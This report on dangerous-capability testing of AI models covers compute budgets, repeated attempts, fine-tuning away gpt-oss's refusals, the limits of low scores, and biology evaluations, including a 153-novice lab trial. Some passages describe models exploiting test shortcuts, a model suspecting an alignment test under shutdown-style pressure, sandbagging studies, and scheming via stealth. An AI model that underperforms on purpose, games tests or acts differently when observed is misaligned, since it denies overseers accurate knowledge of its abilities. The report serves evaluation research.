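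The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve problems. Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose little, partly because testers already use large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench scores barely improved, even from a tiny starting budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

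Hacking tasks give a model many chances to check its work. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data on 71 self-contained hacking challenges, where all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau when seven models attacked two simulated networks. If performance is still rising when a test stops, the score does not measure the model's maximum ability.

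Each further improvement takes more tokens than the last. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

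AISI's runs averaged about $10 each at 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. If cost rose in proportion to tokens, the same test at 1.25 billion tokens would cost nearly $89,000. A large developer can afford that, but it may not be able to wait for the runs to finish before every release, and hacking is only one of the areas it has to test.

Larger token budgets also increase the length of task a model appears able to handle. AISI measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates a model's time horizon as the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised AISI's estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI says the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation. But the direction of the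 change is clear, because models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

Newer models gained more from the extra computing than older ones did. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that keeps the same cap for every model could therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last, and underestimate how fast the risk is growing.

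More computing improves a model's results on some tasks but not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared an attack benchmark with a defence benchmark, in which a model investigates security incidents. Extra computing raised scores on the attack tasks because it let models explore more and gave them more chances to recover from mistakes. It made no meaningful difference on the defence tasks, because models often used it to run more searches after they had already missed the key piece of evidence. Testers therefore need to try several amounts of computing before they can tell whether more would matter.

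### Repeated attempts

Testers can also let a model start again from scratch. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. It therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

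| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

A model's attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a task once will probably misunderstand it again. An average can also obscure big differences between tasks. Suppose a model always solves 5% of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, and after 50 attempts at each task it will still have solved only 5% of them.

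A model's attempts at the same problem can be far from independent. On ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 23% of the puzzles at least once in five tries and 8% all five times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. If every puzzle had been equally hard, a model that solved 8% all five times would have had a 60% chance of solving each one on any given try, and would have solved 99% at least once.

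Wallace and colleagues allowed for this in their study of OpenAI's gpt-oss by replacing k with k^α:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

When α is 1, this is the same as the first formula. When α is smaller, each extra attempt adds less. For example, with α at 0.5, 50 attempts are equivalent to only about seven independent ones, so a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 92%. Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional-level hacking challenges.

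An attacker can benefit from 367 attempts only if failures have few consequences and the attacker can recognise a success. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software can meet both conditions by running the software on a private computer, where they can check whether an exploit works and nobody else sees the failures. Wallace and colleagues think well-resourced attackers may be able to make that many attempts there, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

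Suppose each attack on a live network has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. Each attack therefore has a 9.5% chance of getting the attacker shut out, so even with unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds only 5/(5 + 9.5), or about 34%, of the time. In biology, a failed attempt could also use up weeks of work and scarce materials, and a novice may not be able to tell which of fifty suggested procedures is the right one.

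McFadyen and colleagues also found that feedback helps models. When models could submit more than one answer on Humanity's Last Exam, their success rate rose by 25 points if they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if they did not. A tester who gives a model this feedback is assuming that an attacker could get it too.

### Further training and the gpt-oss study

An attacker who has a model's weights can also train it to be better at a harmful task. Wallace and colleagues tried this on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it in August 2025. A developer can't withdraw downloaded copies of a model or add safeguards to them, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous somebody could make gpt-oss.

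Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one. The team used OpenAI's most effective training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its score on a general science benchmark. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible at biology, where it could use a web browser, and at hacking, where it could use a command line. They did not try to make it better at AI research, because it was far from OpenAI's High threshold in that area and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

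They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below the High threshold in both areas. For biology, they also used three models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge but scored below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it about matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Another downloadable model already matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's tests.

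The training had much less effect on hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance, and o3 still did better. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Gpt-oss had not been refusing hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The team also tried training it on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four points.

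OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either area even after this training (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model would have been. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the trained version did better than the expert baseline. The study also assumed a richer and more skilled attacker than the novice in OpenAI's High threshold for biology.

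The test still did not establish the model's limit. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their comparison with o3 also relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. The comparison with other downloadable models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, since the team did not give those models the same training. But the team warns that developers should also look at absolute risk, because a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

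OpenAI's framework gives releasing a model's weights as its example of when to use further training, so it does not clearly require further training for closed models. For GPT-6 Astra, whose weights OpenAI does not release, OpenAI describes prompting, scaffolds and reduced-refusal versions, and says further training could reveal more. This approach makes sense if attackers can reach Astra only through OpenAI's service. But someone who stole the weights could train the model in ways the tests had not covered, so the choice of test also depends on how good OpenAI's security is.

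### Do developers do enough elicitation?

Critics argue that developers often get much less out of a model than a capable outsider could. One of their main examples comes from early 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks created by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A score of 100% roughly corresponds to a human expert. Anthropic's new model scored 24%, and its previous one, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 21%. But METR had already got 51% from the previous model, and this 30-point gap between testers was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models.

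When Anthropic published its scores, it wrote that they were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it aimed to reduce. Anthropic also used only some of the tasks, and the two organisations may have combined their results differently, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from METR's better elicitation. However, infrastructure can include a model's tools and time limit, which are part of elicitation. If differences in tools or time explain the gap, the critics are largely right.

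The critics also object to how Anthropic counted attempts. Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 65% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic instead reported the success rate for single attempts on a well-known set of programming tasks. That rate is a fair measure of how reliable a model is for an ordinary user, but it understates what an attacker who keeps trying could get.

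OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its more expensive "Pro" settings, which run several lines of reasoning in parallel. Its framework calls for tests at the highest-capability settings, but when it released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, it published safety tests only for the standard version, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed this out in *the current sota model was released without safety evals*. They had noticed the problem after an earlier Pro version did much better than they expected on a biology benchmark. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards, but considered the missing tests a bad precedent.

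When OpenAI released GPT-5, it explained that it doesn't repeat most tests on the Pro setting. Pro uses the same underlying model, so the company treats results for the standard version as "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology because GPT-5 was near the High threshold and parallel reasoning could improve some scores.

The evidence on whether this shortcut is safe is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, and the newest models generally gained less. Wallace and colleagues asked several copies of gpt-oss the same biology questions and took the most popular answer, which did not help. OpenAI could find out whether the shortcut is safe for each new model by running the Pro setting on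 a sample of its tests.

Developers can also reply that they have to test many models quickly. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and saves slower studies, such as laboratory trials and expert attempts to misuse the model, for cases where its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. This uses limited time sensibly if the automated tests reliably show which models need a closer look. But if weak elicitation lowers the automated scores, the model that most needs a slower study may never get one.

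More elicitation is also less valuable when a developer has already decided to apply the relevant safeguards. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, so a better score on its High-level tests would not change much. But it places Astra below Critical, and one result behind that decision was fairly close to the threshold. On a test of predicting how well modified virus shells assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. More elicitation on a test like that could change which safeguards the model gets.

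## Can a low score show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

Astra's low score on the virus-shell test helped keep it below OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology. In cases like this, a developer treats a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That evidence is much weaker than the evidence a high score provides that a model has an ability.

Suppose the organisers of the treasure hunt give their chatbot a new clue. If the chatbot solves the clue, they know that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the organisers may also have worded the question badly, left out a useful tool or stopped too soon. They can never try every prompt, tool and scaffold, so a test gives only a lower bound, a level of ability that the model reaches and may exceed. To show that the hunt is safe, they would need an upper bound, a level that the model does not exceed.

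A test success is evidence of ability only if it is genuine. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Even a genuine success may not carry over to other settings. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions, but its success rate in a real attack could be higher or lower.

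### The objection to "lower bound"

OpenAI accepts that elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". If the organisers know only that their chatbot can solve at least thirteen clues, they can't tell whether it could solve fifteen, the number at which they would write harder clues.

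To make its own decisions, OpenAI needs an upper bound on a model's ability. It gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score it picks in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level. If a model scores below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. The group is then in effect treating the test scores, which are a lower bound on the model's ability, as an upper bound.

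OpenAI says it takes uncertainty about elicitation into account, and it also considers other evidence, such as how sound a test's method was. It could also set its indicative thresholds low enough to leave room for error. But its framework gives no figure for this margin, so a reader can't tell whether a score just under a threshold is reassuring.

### What repeated failures prove

Even a well-designed test leaves some doubt because of chance. A model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

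$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that succeeds on 53% of attempts will fail all four attempts in about one out of every twenty sets of four. Four failures therefore don't rule out that the model succeeds more than half the time.

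Even with a limit of 3% per attempt, an attacker who can try 100 times could have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More generally, if every attempt in a test fails, the result is compatible with an attacker who makes the same number of attempts having up to a 95% chance of at least one success.

To bring that figure down, the testers have to try far more often than the attacker. If the attacker makes m attempts, the highest compatible chance of at least one success is:

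$$P_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{m/n}$$

For this to be 5% or less, testers need about 58 failed runs for every attempt the attacker makes. To cover an attacker who makes ten attempts, they would need about 584 failures in a row on the same task. AISI spent about $10 per run on its hacking tests, and at that rate the runs would cost about $5,800 per task.

These calculations account only for chance. They assume that the attacker uses the model in the same way as the testers, and that the task is a good stand-in for the harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that in the 2024 hacking tests where a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100%, the model reached 71% with that scaffold and only one attempt per task. A thousand attempts with the original setup would have measured the 5% to within about 1.4 percentage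 points, but that figure would still have been far below what the model could do.

More attempts don't make a poor proxy into a good one either. If the chatbot fails to solve a cipher a thousand times, the organisers have learned almost nothing about whether it could help a visitor search the town's photographs for freshly dug soil.

### Rule-out tests

A rule-out test can give something like an upper bound. It is so much easier than the harmful act that failing it is evidence that the model can't enable the act. Suppose the first step in solving every clue in the hunt is to undo a simple code that moves each letter three places along the alphabet. A chatbot that can't do this can't read the clues, so the organisers don't need to test it on the harder steps.

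The strength of this evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail the easy test too. Suppose the organisers think there is a 20% chance that their chatbot could solve the hunt. A capable chatbot would fail the easy test 2% of the time, and an incapable one would fail it 90% of the time. If the chatbot fails, the chance that it is nevertheless capable is:

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.02}{0.20 \times 0.02 + 0.80 \times 0.90} \approx 0.6\%$$

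Now suppose the organisers are so bad at elicitation that a capable chatbot would fail 30% of the time. The same calculation gives 7.7%, about fourteen times the earlier figure. An easy test can tolerate worse elicitation than a hard one, but there is still a limit.

METR's template for a company's safety framework includes a simple test for ruling out dangerous abilities. The company chooses several general benchmarks and sets a score for each, conservatively below the best results of early 2024. A model counts as below the danger threshold only if it falls short of every score. This spares a company with a weak model the expense of specialised tests. It doesn't help with the strongest models, which passed such scores long ago. Their developers have to use harder tests, and the closer a test is in difficulty to the harmful act, the weaker the evidence that a model which fails it lacks the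 dangerous ability.

Developers can also be wrong about which abilities an act requires. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. The safety case assumed that a model needs both stealth, or acting without overseers noticing, and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, for instance if its input happened to contain the information it needed. The reviewers recommended that the argument require both abilities to be missing, so that a low score on only one would no longer be enough to rule out severe harm.

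### Safety margins

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* proposes a different remedy, in which developers could add a safety buffer to each result, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation or better tests would find. If the organisers thought that a skilled user could get the chatbot to solve three more clues, they would treat its score of thirteen as sixteen. That is above their threshold of fifteen, so they would write harder clues.

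It is difficult to choose the size of the margin. In AISI's experiments, larger computing budgets added 0.3 points on some benchmarks and about 12 on others. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a model that scored anywhere from 20% to 80% on the same set of command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold. A margin of 60 points would put almost any model over almost any threshold, while a margin of 5 points would often be too small. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached a model's best performance, and without one the margin is partly a guess.

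Even if a developer's margin is a guess, publishing it is better than leaving it unstated, because outsiders could later compare it with what other people got the same model to do. The developer could then correct its next margin.

Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also used a buffer to cover the time between tests. The companies tested for milder "precursor" abilities, which they expected to appear before the dangerous ones, so they would have time to react. Barnett and Thiergart object that a dangerous ability could emerge before the next scheduled test. It could also appear at the same time as its precursor if one improvement in the model produced both.

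### A model of testing as lower-bound estimation

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how far test results fall behind an AI system's real abilities. The model puts danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples. The testers' estimate of the system's level is the highest level at which any test detects danger. In the model, tests aimed above the system's true level never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

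The quality of the tests can vary along the scale. Bova and colleagues represent it with a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which tests detect danger around level u. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level a is then:

$$P(\hat{y} \le a) = \exp\left(-\int_a^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the integral is k(y_t − a). Once the system is well above zero, the estimate falls short of the true value by about 1/k on average. The shortfall is half a unit when the sensitivity is 2 and two units when it is 0.5.

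The same formula gives the probability that testers notice when a system has crossed a danger threshold y*:

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - e^{-k(y_t - y^*)}$$

This probability is zero when the system reaches the threshold and rises only as the system moves beyond it. A developer that waits for a test to show that the system has crossed the threshold will therefore always act late. The table shows the average delay, in units of the danger scale, for examples with a threshold of 5. The average includes only cases where testers notice the crossing.

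| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never noticing, up to level 10 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |

Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, but the pattern shows that weak tests above the threshold do the most damage when the tests around it are also poor, because testers who miss the crossing have little chance of detecting it later. If testers set the threshold above level 6, where sensitivity is already very low, they miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

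Bova and colleagues conclude that developers should divide a limited budget between tests near the current estimated level of danger and tests for more severe abilities. If developers test only near the current level, they increasingly underestimate the danger. If they test only for a distant threshold, they don't see the danger increasing and may wrongly relax. A developer that starts late also has to build more tests in less time and knows less about the trend. Bova and colleagues expect competition to make these problems worse by leaving less time to build tests for the most capable systems.

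A developer can also use the formula to size a safety margin. Suppose it wants a 95% chance that its tests raise an alarm by the time the true danger reaches 5. It has to set the alarm 3/k below that level, where k is the tests' sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 2, the alarm should go off at an estimate of 3.5. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it would have to go off at −1, which is off the scale, so the developer would need better tests because no margin could provide that much confidence.

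In practice, nobody knows the value of k. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer the sensitivity of published tests. Their model also leaves out false alarms and puts every danger on one scale, though a real system can be dangerous in only some ways. They left a corresponding model of upper bounds to future work.

### Elicitation stronger than any attacker's

For misuse, testers only need to get at least as much out of a model as any attacker could, even if that falls short of the absolute limit of its ability. In the formula for maximum harm, E′ can therefore leave out any method that no attacker will ever be able to use.

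Barnett and Thiergart think a low score can in principle show that a model lacks a dangerous ability if testers have advantages that attackers lack. A developer can give its testers a version of the model that refuses fewer requests and let them train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. The testers then have a good chance of outdoing an amateur attacker. They lose this advantage if the developer releases the model's weights or somebody steals them.

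State attackers are a harder case because they have money and specialists, and their skill is partly classified, so testers don't know what standard they have to beat. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a state might not bother to extract much from a model that is no better than its own experts. That would change if the model had abilities the experts lacked or let the state automate attacks on a new scale.

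Because attackers' methods keep improving after a release, testers would also have to repeat their work for as long as the model was available.

This approach doesn't work for a model that causes harm on its own initiative, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out. Testers would need to get close to the model's true limit, not just bring out more of its ability than human attackers could.

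### The assumptions behind a low score

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions about existing models that must hold for a low score to be good evidence of safety, and judge how well developers could justify each.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by a model acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | May be justifiable, though difficult for state attackers | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
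| A model must succeed at the proxy to succeed at the harmful act | May be justifiable with enough expertise | No clear way to justify it |
| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | May be justifiable if testers have better access than attackers | No clear way to justify it |

A low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if all three conditions hold. Excellent elicitation helps little if the test uses the wrong task, and even a perfect proxy for one threat doesn't show whether the model could enable another.

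Developers can partly check each assumption. To check elicitation, they can give the same model to a second team, or see whether scores are still rising when the computing budget runs out. To check a proxy, they can look for people or models that fail it but succeed at a more realistic version of the task. To check the threat models, they can ask outside experts to look for missing routes to harm. These checks can disprove an assumption but can't prove it. If the second team scores no higher than the first, for example, both may have missed the same technique. Developers can still reasonably become more confident in an assumption as capable people keep trying and failing to disprove it.

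Forecasts about future models depend on seven assumptions. Developers must foresee the threats, choose good proxies for precursor abilities, and elicit those abilities fully. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous abilities and appear early enough for testers to catch them. Developers must also track everything that makes models more capable and use it to make accurate predictions. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible if developers report honestly. They see no rigorous way, at present, to show that precursors are necessary or that they appear early enough, and forecasters have no track record.

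Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have independent experts review them, and stop development of a high-risk system if the experts find the justification inadequate. This would at least show which assumptions a claim of safety depends on. But they also say that nobody can yet justify the assumptions about models acting alone. Strictly applied, their rule would halt any high-risk system whose safety case relied on such tests, however well the developer had carried them out. They accept this, but a regulator who thought the risk was small probably would not.

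### Models that recognise tests or underperform

A low score is also misleading if the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call "sandbagging". A model can recognise a test without sandbagging, so signs that it recognised the test do not show that it is hiding an ability.

OpenAI's playbook gives an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored between 99.6% and 100% on the tasks, so it showed little sign of holding back. However, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, compared with none in a version without the threat.

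Models that recognise they are being tested are a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. Such behaviour reflects propensity rather than ability, so a model that declines to attack a simulated network may or may not be able to attack it.

Testers can find evidence of a hidden ability only by later getting the model to perform better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes raised honest models' scores too.

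Those false alarms are a serious flaw in a method for catching deception. They matter less to a developer that only wants to know how capable a model could become, because a higher score after a little training is relevant whatever caused the earlier low score. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that such training works only where people can supply correct examples. It might not reveal an ability beyond what humans know how to do.

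In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves that no test of behaviour can distinguish a weaker model from an exact imitation of it, however hard the examiner presses. A model that notices every difference its examiner notices, and perhaps more, can answer as if it noticed less, but a less perceptive model can't fake the reverse because it gives the same answer to two questions that look identical to it. The result concerns what is possible in principle and does not show that any current model is imitating a weaker one.

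OpenAI treats sandbagging as a research category and lists two possible responses. It could use an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance, or use a "conservative upper bound" on the results from tests where the model did not hold back. The second is close to the safety margin that critics asked for, but OpenAI mentions it only for sandbagging and does not explain how to calculate it. Testers would also need to know when the model was not holding back, and this was hard to establish in the auditing experiment.

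### Safeguards when a test cannot rule an ability out

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by taking precautions before they have proof. OpenAI's framework commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has formally decided it has. The company did so with Astra in cybersecurity, and developers have taken similar precautions in biology.

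The argument for this approach depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose the organisers of the treasure hunt would need two days to write harder clues, and a chatbot that solved the old ones would ruin all fourteen days of the hunt. Writing new clues makes sense if the chance of a chatbot solving the old ones is more than 2/14, or about 14%. For a developer, unnecessary safeguards mean delays, expense and some refusals of legitimate requests, while missing safeguards could contribute to thousands of deaths. A fairly small chance of danger can therefore justify safeguards.

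Precaution doesn't entirely remove the need for an upper bound. No test can rule out an ability with certainty, so a developer that required certainty would have to put its strictest safeguards on every model, even very weak ones. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to leave those safeguards off, and that decision raises the same questions about proxies, margins and elicitation.

Precautions can also be expensive. OpenAI's precautions in August 2026 included pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training based on rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer facing these costs has a reason to decide that it has ruled an ability out, especially if its competitors are not pausing.

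Taking precautions makes the exact maximum less important, but only for harms already on a developer's list. Harder clues won't stop a visitor who uses the chatbot to design a fake token.

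## Do biological and chemical tests reach the worst case?

Someone planning a biological or chemical attack would have to choose an agent, get materials, succeed at difficult laboratory work and release the agent. Developers can't legally or safely test the whole process, so each test covers only part of it. The table shows the four main testing methods.

| Method | What testers do | Part of the path | Main gap |
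|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Give the model questions about biology or chemistry | Background knowledge | Nobody has to use the answers |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Ask the model why an experiment failed or what is wrong with a procedure | Advice during laboratory work | Nobody carries out the advice |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists try to get harmful help from the model and rate what they get | Planning, across most of the path | The plans stay on paper, and the ratings are subjective |
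| Trials with human participants | Compare people who have the model with people who don't | Planning or hands-on work, depending on the trial | Trials are slow and use safe stand-in tasks |

### Epoch AI's review

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, covers the biological tests of eight AI developers. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published information about biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

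Most of the public question sets had reached saturation, meaning models scored so high that the tests no longer showed their limits. On these sets, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but clearly above them by mid-2025.

Ho and Berg thought a low score on these questions was a good sign that a model added little risk, but they found a high score hard to interpret. In one popular set, the question writers put errors into published laboratory procedures and ask the model to find them. Real mistakes may look quite different. An attacker could also look up the correct procedure, so it is unclear how much a model with a high score adds to the risk.

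Outsiders could not judge many of the other tests. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic seemed to treat five times that score, or 125%, as a sign of significant extra risk, but had not said whether scores could go above 100%. Developers have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained omissions like the range of a scale.

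Ho and Berg also found that the tests barely covered two obstacles that sceptics consider most important: the physical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. They weren't sure how much these obstacles matter. Virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

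They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, largely because the tests showed so little either way. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, since nobody could rule out the danger.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Ho and Berg considered one common benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, much more informative than the others. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in virology experiments, and many include images. The question writers chose practical problems whose answers are hard to find on the internet. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Some questions have several correct answers, and the main score seems to give no credit for finding only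 some of them, which probably helps explain the experts' low scores.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used the same test to compare novices with and without AI, and also covered several other sets of computer-based biology tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives more recent scores for models working alone.

| Who answered | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
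|---|---|
| Novices with the internet but no AI | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22.1% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 alone | 59% |

These figures come from different versions of the test, so small differences mean little. On an older version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, which reverses their order. But the gap between the models and the experts is far too large to attribute to differences between versions.

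The novices who had AI scored 5.4 times as high as those who didn't, and slightly higher than the experts. Across all the tasks in the study, AI raised accuracy roughly 3.5 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's reported improvement of 4.16 times appears to be a ratio of odds.

Anthropic counts a score as notable if it is at least the experts' average of 22.1%. All three Claude models in the table score more than twice that, so passing this mark no longer distinguishes one new model from the next.

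### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

These results might lead someone to expect a novice with AI to do several times better in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most had ten or fewer participants or were short.

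The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

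Participants worked alone. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. Together they represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was one that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks.

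| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the AI group did no better. It did better at growing cells, but with everybody counted, a difference that large could fairly easily have come from chance. The difference was statistically significant among people who attended almost every session, but excluding dropouts can make the groups less comparable.

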